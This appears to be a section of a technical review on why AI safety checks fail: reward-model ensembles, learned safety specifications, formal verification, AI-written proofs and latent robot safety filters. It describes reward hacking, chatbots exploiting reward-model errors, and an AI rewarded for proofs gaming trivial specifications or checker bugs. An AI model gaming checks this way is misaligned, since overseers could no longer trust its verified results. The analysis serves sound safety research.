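Chatbot developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then optimise the chatbot against the reward model. The answers improve at first, but eventually they get worse while the predicted reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

An ensemble of reward models is a natural defence, since an answer that exploits an error in one model may score badly with the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label the data and to evaluate the results. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

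In one test, the system generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. Scoring each answer by its lowest reward from any of the five models prevented over-optimisation, and so did subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models. With noisy labels, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model, though plain averaging still over-optimised. When the researchers instead trained the chatbot against the ensemble, these two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for departing from the original chatbot.

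Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but pairs built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles built from different language models worked better than ensembles built from one, and both beat a single reward model. But with every ensemble, chatbots trained to be helpful still overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short.

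Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it unless they get additional information about unfamiliar answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged a model's solutions to school maths problems, and training rewarded their average verdict. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept improving, so using judges from different developers was not enough to prevent the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models converges on the right result as it grows, but if the members share a bias, their errors do not cancel.

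Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure how much the overlap matters. If J judges are equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as this many independent judges would:

**effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).**

In one of their audits, four judges counted as about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1.8. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the other four.

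In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and the judges picked one answer per problem. At least one answer was right for about 37% of the problems. Five judges together picked a right answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge on average. Using the judges' lowest score instead of their average made no clear difference.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If the true quality of some answers were lower, and every judge's error on those answers were higher by the same amount, every score would stay the same, and so would the disagreement between judges. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about quality that doesn't come from the judges.

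### Two errors in a learned specification

A learned safety specification can be wrong for two different reasons. Let "usual label" mean the verdict that the people who label the training data would give most often. Then

**learned verdict − actual harm = (learned verdict − usual label) + (usual label − actual harm).**

Suppose the plant trains a classifier on inspectors' verdicts about past releases. If the inspectors correctly label gas Y harmful every time, but all their examples come from daytime, the classifier may still approve releasing it at night. That error is in the first bracket. More labels would correct it, particularly for the releases a planner is likely to choose. An ensemble might also reveal it, but only if its members extrapolate differently from day to night.

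Suppose gas Y has no smell and the inspectors believe it is harmless. The classifier learns to approve it and reproduces their verdicts perfectly, so the first bracket is zero and all the error is in the second. More labels of the same kind will only make the classifier more confident, and the members of an ensemble will agree because they have all learned the inspectors' verdicts correctly. The same happens if someone deceives the inspectors about what the plant released.

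Random mistakes in labelling belong in the first bracket. If each inspector independently gets a case wrong 25% of the time, the majority of 11 inspectors is wrong only about 3% of the time. But if all 11 share a false belief about gas Y, the majority is wrong about it every time. Coste and colleagues added random noise to the labels, and their gold model was right by definition. Their experiment is good evidence that ensembles reduce the first error, but it could not have tested whether they reduce the second.

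The short summaries in *Helping or Herding?* may be an example of exploiting a gap in the specification. A summary that makes very few claims can contain few errors, so the reward models may have judged factual accuracy correctly. If so, the mistake was using factual accuracy as the whole reward, and no ensemble trained to judge accuracy would correct that.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design partly addresses wrong labels. It would record an inspector's report as the fact that the inspector wrote "gas Y is harmless", and treat the harmlessness of gas Y as a separate unknown. If hospital admissions rise after every release, the Predictor can infer that the inspector was wrong, whereas a classifier trained to match the reports can't. This requires evidence from outside the reports and a system for separating facts from claims, for which the paper only lists requirements. It also helps only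 with mistakes of fact, since hospital records won't resolve a disagreement about how much illness is acceptable.

### Completing the plant's rule

The engineers at the plant can now change both parts of the safety check. They can add gas Y to the rule, and they can supplement the three wind models with a world model in which the tank leaks. All four combinations still reject plan B.

| Rule covers | World models | Worst case for plan C | Worst case for plan D | Planner's choice | True chance of harm |
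|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas X | Three wind models | 0% | 0% | C | 100% |
| Gas X | Wind models and a leaking tank | 0% | 0% | C | 100% |
| Gases X and Y | Three wind models | 100% | 0% | D | 20% |
| Gases X and Y | Wind models and a leaking tank | 100% | 20% | A | 0.1% |

The planner picks the safe plan A only if the rule includes gas Y and the models include a leaking tank. If only the rule changes, the planner moves from plan C to plan D.

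Inverse reward design or a cautious reading of "harm" could lead the planner to treat gas Y as dangerous even if nobody had named it, which would rule out plan C. Plan D would still pass, as it did in the actual-harm test, because the planner predicts that it won't release gas Y.

A check that covers both kinds of error has to take the worst case over every pairing of a world model from one set with a definition of harm from another. If the first set contains the true dynamics and the second contains the right definition, every plan that passes has a true chance of actual harm below the limit. If each set has a 5% chance of missing the truth, the guarantee holds with probability at least 90%. The engineers can estimate the first 5% from measurements of wind and gas, but they have no comparable way to estimate the second, because the plant's measurements fit every definition of harm equally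 well.

The completed rule still lists only two gases. Suppose that plan E, worth 85, gives off an unlisted toxic gas, Z. Plan E passes the check in the last row of the table, and the planner ranks it above plan A. A rule against every emission the engineers have not approved would block plan E, but it would also block harmless steam if they forgot to approve it. Even that rule works only if the world model predicts the release. If the model has no variable for gas Z, plan E passes any rule the engineers apply to the model's predictions.

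## Proofs of safety that rest on a model and a specification

A safety check that runs a few thousand simulations can miss a rare accident even if its world model is perfect. A mathematical proof can cover every situation the model allows, and a computer can check each step. But the proof doesn't show that the world model or the safety specification is correct.

### Three components and their levels

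The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the specification assigns every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance that the policy breaks a rule in that model. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range. The verifier can produce a full proof, an upper limit on the chance of a violation, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer runs longer.

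The definition allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, in place of a single model, and it allows the same for specifications. Worst-case planning over wind models therefore fits it, as does the Bayesian oracle with its weighted theories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications because an adequate one is so hard to write.

They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

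| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties |
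| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the rule must hold in every possible world | Rules that an AI assembles from parts people have audited |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

The verifier has its own scale, from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and an upper bound on the true chance of failure is level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

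On these scales, Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom simulator is a level 1 world model, and the chemical plant's limit on gas X is a level 3 specification. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on the other. A level 5 proof would have to show that the fence reading for gas X stays under the limit in any conceivable weather, so no error in the wind model could undermine it. As in the replacement tests, plan C would still get through, and plan D would get through if the specification improved but the world model did not.

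The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification, so how complete the model has to be depends on the specification. Gas Y is irrelevant to a rule about gas X, so a model that omits gas Y meets the requirement. Engineers who followed the definition exactly would have no reason to check the tank in plan D.

### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to allow for an imperfect model. Suppose someone proves that a policy meets its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

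**(1 − ε)ⁿ.**

The proof applies to reality as long as the model is right at every step. If the chance of a model error at each step is at most ε, the chance of no errors in n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001, this bound is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and about 37% for 1,000. If a step lasts an hour, 1,000 steps is about six weeks. To guarantee 99% over that period, the engineers would need an ε of about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps.

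These figures are minimums. A wrong prediction does not always lead to a violation, so a policy with a bound of 37% may fail less than 63% of the time.

The multiplication is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there has been no error so far. Suppose a valve sticks exactly once in every 1,000 steps, at a random step that the model does not predict. The chance of an error at any step is 0.001, but every run of 1,000 steps contains one, so the chance of a run without errors is zero, not the 37% that the multiplication gives.

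The bound also requires ε to hold in the states that the chosen plan visits, but engineers usually measure a model's error as an average over past operation. Suppose the wind model is wrong whenever the wind is light and easterly, which happens in one hour out of 1,000. If a plan releases gas only in that wind, the model is wrong at every release. If a plan visits each state at most k times as often as past operation did, its error rate can be up to k times the average. When k is 100, an average of 0.001 can rise to 0.1, and the bound for ten steps can fall from 99% to 35%. For states that past operation never reached, the average sets no limit on the error. A planner also tends to select plans whose risk the model underestimates, so an average over ordinary plans is likely to be too optimistic.

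Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They would also monitor it for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup system ready to take over. A ten-step approval has a bound of 99%, but 100 of these approvals in a row cover 1,000 steps. The bound for the whole period is then 37% again, unless the engineers use the intervals to find and correct errors.

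In the inequality for the chance of harm, the calculation limits only the first term, to 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### Too complex to model, too vague to specify

A common objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough for such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. For example, the model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can check the plan against the whole list. This works only for uncertainty that somebody has thought to include.

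They also reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer a written model even if the proof turns out to be weak.

Their boldest reply is that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger to humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a proof of safety requires knowledge that a dangerous system can do without. To release a toxic gas, a system has to predict that the valve will open, but it doesn't have to predict what the gas will do to people downwind.

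The other common objection is that harm is too vague to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and that a rule may need to be highly accurate to withstand a strong planner. They answer that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should do, which is true but doesn't make the task easier. They also expect better AI to help, for instance by generating cases in which two candidate rules give different results. That would be useful, but if both rules omit gas Y, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

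Critics think the proposal promises too much. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes formal verification as one of several methods but says many papers substantially over-claim. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world.

Dickson's main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to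 about 40%.

The dispute is sharpest over machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that to prove a machine can't make anything harmful, researchers would have to simulate a virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In a reply published with Dickson's essay, a reader calls this argument a straw man, because the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain pathogens.

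The original paper supports both readings. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early targets, but elsewhere they propose rejecting any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health. The narrow rule needs little more than a list and a way to match sequences to it, but it misses any dangerous virus that is not on the list. The broad rule covers such viruses, but applying it requires a world model that can predict which sequences are dangerous, and Dickson says nobody can simulate the biology involved. Choosing between the rules therefore largely means choosing between the risk of a specification gap and the risk of a world-model error.

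Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a given machine matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor would make the world model wrong about that machine, and finding either would take repeated physical inspection, which a person using a chatbot over the internet can't do.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a research programme based on similar ideas, called Safeguarded AI. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. That success would then help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs before they take effect.

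The programme's director has since revised the plan. The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons. AI had progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

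Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops tools that help people audit specifications and assumptions by showing them edge cases and counterexamples. Another part studies how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. The thesis also discusses the problem Dickson raised, that an outsider needs good reason to believe a proof is about the system in question.

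The thesis suggests that verification of scientific models with uncertain causes may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a large concession for safety, because a consistent model of the wind can still be wrong.

Software is a sensible place to start because people designed and documented the processors it runs on. A world model for software should therefore be much easier to get right than a model of the weather or the human body.

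### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Even there, proofs have rested on false assumptions. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three pieces of research software with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent when messages are lost or a server crashes. The protocols that achieve this are notoriously hard to program correctly.

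The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked, because even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. A formal description of the design is not enough to prevent them. Raft, a protocol that Verdi implements, has such a description, yet Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes faults in Raft programs whose code has not been proved correct.

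Fonseca and colleagues did find 16 bugs elsewhere in the three systems.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "shim layer", which connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used one that can lose or duplicate messages | World-model error |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice | Specification gap |
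| The verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries installed, IronFleet's tools could approve an incorrect program | Failure of the verifier |

A proved program's world model describes how everything around the program behaves, and the 11 shim-layer bugs arose where that description was false. Verdi's server relied on each client request arriving in one piece, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Verdi also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another crash happened in code that the developers had generated from their proof. A function that was correct in the proof's world model, where memory never runs out, ran out of memory when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

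Programmers can often make a false assumption true, whereas staff at the chemical plant cannot change the wind to match the forecast. Collecting incoming data until the request is complete fixes Verdi's crash, because the proved code then receives whole requests, as its proof assumes.

IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once. Clients resend a request when they get no reply, so if the server doesn't recognise duplicates, a customer might pay twice. IronFleet's code did recognise them, but when Fonseca and colleagues turned this feature off by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not think their guarantee covered duplicates, and they added a comment to the code to say so. Whether the omission counts as a gap depends on what users expect, and Fonseca and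 colleagues argue that for most applications they expect the stronger guarantee.

The other gap was in a small photo-sharing program that came with Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. By mistake, it checked that the post was not empty. This check could never fail, because the program had just confirmed that the post contained the word "Uploaded".

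The sample is three prototypes and 16 bugs, and the two kinds of bug are not equally easy to find, so these counts don't show that world-model errors are five times as common as specification gaps. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, which is easy to notice. Neither specification bug made the existing programs do anything wrong, and the researchers could recognise them only by comparing the specifications with what users would want.

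The seven-line change suggests a way to find such gaps, which Fonseca and colleagues call negative testing. Their tool deliberately breaks parts of a program and runs the verifier again. If the broken program still passes, the specification doesn't cover whatever the tool broke. Engineers at a plant with a filter for gas Y could do the same by removing the filter in the simulation. If every plan still passed, they would know that the rule ignores gas Y. The method only works for existing protections, so it would miss this gap at a plant without the filter.

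### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs about software took experts years to write. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because a language model that writes a bad proof does no damage. The proof checker rejects it, and the model tries again.

Within a year this was happening on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work began from fuzz tests, which are small programs that call a library with many different inputs to see whether it crashes. Unlike a fuzz test, which can try only some inputs, a proof can cover all inputs up to a given size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026),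 the proofs for 239 such tests show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. One was a security hole in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

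The world model behind these proofs describes a RISC-V processor and the way Linux runs a program on it. Claude worked on the compiled program, which contains the instructions the processor executes, rather than its source code. This leaves fewer assumptions that could be false, because the proofs don't rely on a description of the programming language or on the compiler that translates it. The security company Zellic gives the same reason for working on compiled programs in its own proof for x86, a more widely used type of processor that is harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes Zellic's proof is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program of its kind.

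Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a lot must still be trusted, since a mistake in the model of the processor or of Linux could invalidate a proof. Real hardware can also behave in ways that such models leave out, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical properties. A proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not carry over to a laptop with a different processor, because the compiler produces different instructions for that processor.

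Moving from source code to compiled code doesn't change the specification, which in this case requires little. A library for unpacking compressed files could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy it. The specification also doesn't cover functions that no fuzz test calls, and it doesn't require a library to keep passwords secret. Claude proved more about the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format. OpenNET reports a proof that this code conforms to the format's published standard, so always returning the wrong file would presumably violate that specification.

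Most of the faults reported from this new work were in ordinary code that no one had yet proved anything about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software package in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus regard the fixes as good news but say that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct. A Lean description of a program is itself a model, and if Claude described the program wrongly, any proof would be about a different program.

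No one seems to have done a count like the 2017 one for faults that survived an AI-written proof, but the dangers Keles describes fall into the same groups. The models of processors and operating systems need their own testing, and the specifications may be trivial. Experts used to guard against trivial specifications by reviewing each other's work and building on it, but even the systems they reviewed had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than those experts could review.

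The proof checker can also fail by accepting an invalid proof. Kleppmann thinks this is virtually impossible if the checker is small and itself verified. Keles reports that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether an AI might have exploited a bug in the checker, and increasingly validate the results with a separate tool. The concern is reasonable, because a checker's mistakes matter more when an AI can keep trying.

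An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can get a worthless proof accepted without exploiting a bug in the checker. The easiest property to prove is one that no program could violate, like the check in Chapar's photo-sharing program. That check was a person's mistake, but an AI rewarded for completed proofs would have a reason to prefer such properties.

Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program they have proved, and what the proof assumes. For the chemical plant, such a statement might be that gas X stays below 5 ppm at the fence if the wind model is right. Anyone who knew that the plant also handles gas Y could then see that the proof does not cover it.

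## A cooking robot whose learned model leaves out temperature

The chemical plant's engineers can add gas Y to their rule because they wrote the rule in terms of gases. For some robots, the safety specification is a neural network, which nobody can edit this way. Its only input is the world model's compressed summary of the camera images, so if the summary leaves out a hazard, the specification can't cover it.

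### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the latent safety filter, which UNISafe later extended with an ensemble. In the paper's main experiment, a robot arm handles an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. It is very hard to write equations for a soft bag full of sweets, but anyone can see a spill in a photograph.

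Like UNISafe, the filter has an encoder that produces a latent state z, learned dynamics f that predict the effect of a movement a, and a failure classifier ℓ. The classifier's score is negative for failures and positive otherwise. The safety value V is then:

**V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over a of V( f(z, a) ) ).**

The minimum keeps the worst score along the way, and the maximum assumes the robot always makes the best available movement. A negative V means the model predicts that the robot can no longer avoid failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In a simulated task with blocks that could topple, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

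A second policy, trained to keep V as high as possible, overrides any proposed movement that would make V too low. In the block task, the filter reduced the share of attempts that knocked over a block from 36% to 20%. With the Skittles, it stopped a human operator from yanking the bag up by its closed end but let the operator lift it by the open end.

All of this happens in the latent space. Nakamura and colleagues write that the robot can only offer to try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Two situations with the same latent state get the same score, however they differ.

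### Wax on a hotplate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a hazard that an ordinary camera can't measure. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax had to stay below 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using the same 180 recordings of a person controlling the arm as it lifted the pan. Both models' failure labels came from the infrared camera, so even the colour-only classifier learned from correct labels.

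In each of 20 trials, the robot's ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, and the filter had to intervene. The filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter failed to do so in 85% of trials.

The colour-only filter intervened at a lower average temperature than the infrared filter did, but its override usually left the pan where it was. When Kim and colleagues had the colour-only model predict the result of a recorded lift, it wrongly predicted overheating. If lifting the pan and leaving it both look unsafe, the safety value does not favour lifting.

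Other predictions fit this explanation. Over 16 steps, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of all cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. The two models missed real overheating about equally often, in 1.8% and 2.0% of cases.

In a simulation of the same problem, a vehicle started on a hot area and had to leave before it overheated, but the colour images showed burn marks only after it had left. The infrared filter made the vehicle accelerate away. The colour-only filter kept it on the hot area, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. The labels defined failure by heat, but the classifier had learned to recognise only burn marks, so the override avoided those.

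### Rice in an opaque bottle

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an "estimation gap", because the robot can't tell from the images whether it is breaking the limit now. They also studied "prediction gaps", where the robot can recognise a failure once it happens but can't foresee it.

The experiment used 650 recordings of an arm tilting an opaque bottle. The bottle was full of rice in half of the recordings and empty in the rest. A recording counted as a failure once more than five spilled grains were visible. One world model used only colour images, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger.

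The researchers ran a policy trained to pour in 50 trials with a full bottle, without intervening, and recorded each model's predicted chance of a spill. The colour-only model predicted a chance below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one. A full bottle and an empty one look the same from outside, so the colour-only model could at best predict an average of what happens with each.

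### Why accuracy hid the problem

Kim and colleagues propose mutual information as a way to find estimation gaps before a robot goes into use. It measures how much an image X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

**I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).**

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty after. Dividing the difference by H(Y) gives a scale from 0, where the image gives no information about the label, to 1, where it determines the label. The researchers estimate it by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output. This gives a lower bound, since a better classifier might extract more information.

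| Camera images of the wax | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Mutual information (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 87.0% | 62.6% | 0.221 |
| Infrared | 96.9% | 98.3% | 0.801 |
| Both | 97.9% | 98.8% | 0.853 |

An accuracy of 87% can be misleading because most images show safe wax. If 87 images in 100 are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is 87% accurate even though it has learned nothing from the images. Its mutual information would be zero, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe images and on unsafe ones, would be 50%, so either measure would reveal the problem. The figures are rough because the wax test set contained only four recordings.

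Mutual information does not detect prediction gaps. Colour images scored 0.962 on this measure in the rice task, because the camera shows the rice as soon as it has spilled. The two models were also almost equally accurate at predicting spills 16 steps ahead, at 98.2% for the colour-only model and 98.5% for the model with touch. The difference was clear only in the few cases where they disagreed, when the model with touch was right about three quarters of the time.

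### Remedies that make the robot more cautious

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone, so the finished robot needs no infrared camera. The temperatures below are averages, each followed by one standard deviation, converted from the infrared camera's brightness scale.

| World model | Lifted the pan | Temperature when the filter stepped in |
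|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 69 ± 6°C |
| Colour and infrared | 100% | 71 ± 1.5°C |
| Colour only, with infrared as a training target | 100% | 67 ± 4°C |

The third model's override had learned that lifting the pan helps. But the model's images still revealed almost nothing about the temperature, with a mutual information of 0.15, so the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with infrared. This would be inconvenient for a cook who needs the wax at 70°C.

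For the rice, the researchers kept the models and changed the threshold at which the filter blocks a pour. Using 50 recorded spills, they chose thresholds that should let through about 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. The colour-only model underestimated the risk so often that its threshold had to be set at a 2% predicted chance of a spill, compared with 24% for the model with touch.

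| World model | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters now allowed equally few spills. The colour-only filter did so by blocking nearly every pour, including 82% of pours from an empty bottle, which were harmless. The bound also depends on future spills resembling the 50 recorded ones.

### Model error or specification gap?

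The wax failure looks like a world-model error, because the model leaves out temperature. It also looks like a specification gap, because no rule about colour-based latent states can express "above 72°C". Neither of the two replacement tests from the chemical plant clearly separates these explanations here.

The true-dynamics test replaces the predictions with what really happens and keeps the rule. Suppose the pan actually reaches 75°C without looking any different. The rule accepts only latent states, so an encoder has to represent the hot pan as one. The old encoder gives it the same latent state as a cooler pan, and the classifier passes it. A new encoder could include the temperature, but the old classifier has no scores for the new latent states. The engineers would have to train another classifier, which would mean replacing the rule as well as the model.

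In the actual-harm test, the model stays the same and people judge the outcome it predicts. The prediction corresponds to a picture of a pan that might be at 68°C or 75°C, so people can't tell whether the outcome is harmful. They could estimate how often pans that look like this are too hot, but the estimate depends on which pans they count. If one in 200 of these pans was too hot in the training recordings, the plan would pass a 1% limit. But the true share could be far higher if the robot leaves pans on the hotplate for much longer than the person in the recordings did.

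| Test | Input to the rule | Verdict on the pan at 75°C |
|---|---|---|
| Original check | Predicted latent state, without temperature | Safe |
| True dynamics, old encoder | Latent state of the real colour image | Safe |
| True dynamics, new encoder | Latent state that includes temperature | Undefined |
| Actual harm | A predicted picture of the pan | Undefined |
| Both replaced | The real temperature | Unsafe |

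*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem that a goal written in the terms of one model may have no meaning in the model that replaces it. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, but it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc proposes carrying the goal across by matching each state of the new model to the states of the old one that behave most like it. This worked for an agent whose goal was the right-hand end of a corridor that turned out to have five squares instead of four. The method would not help the cooking robot, because the old model has only one state for a hot pan and a cool pan that look the same, so both would inherit the same score.

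A model can also leave out a variable without making any error in its own predictions. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole on a short track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is changing, but drops the cart's position. The pole moves in the same way wherever the cart is, so a latent model can predict these two numbers perfectly. In two simulated runs with identical latent histories, one cart left the track after 9.0 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions, including the error signal in Cao and Bansal's filter, can tell the runs apart.

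If a world-model error is a difference between what the model predicts and what happens, the cart's model has none, because it predicts nothing about the cart's position. Strictly, then, the cart case is a specification gap. The wax robot had a specification gap and also a world-model error, because its model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would cause overheating.

Both wax failures happened because the model left out temperature, so neither of the usual repairs would be enough. The 72°C limit was already correct, and more colour images with correct labels would still not show the temperature. In the earlier division of a learned specification's errors, this one lies between the classifier and its labels, but more labels can't correct it. The robot needs another sensor or a wider safety margin. Wang and colleagues place such failures in a separate stage, before prediction, and note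 that a latent state can be good enough to reconstruct images but still lack the information needed to predict a hazard.

A margin is possible only if the missing variable can do limited damage. Mootz and colleagues prove that the filter then has to allow for the largest drop in safety among situations that share a latent state, as well as for errors in the latent model. A pan on a hotplate has a maximum temperature, so a large enough margin would work, but it might prevent the robot from melting any wax.

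They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and required half of them to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The requirement reduced the typical estimated drop from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the middle of the track scores 1 and the edge scores 0. It did not reduce the latent model's prediction errors, so checking those errors would not have shown which encoders kept the position.

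### Why an ensemble may agree

Disagreement within an ensemble does not reliably reveal a missing variable. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict the next latent state in a simulation where a robot pushes a block across a table. When they made the surface slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual level. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

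The camera images showed the block still sliding after a push, which was evidence that the surface was slippery. But the networks had not learned to use the block's response to earlier pushes, so none of them represented the change. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble of the same kind would not help.

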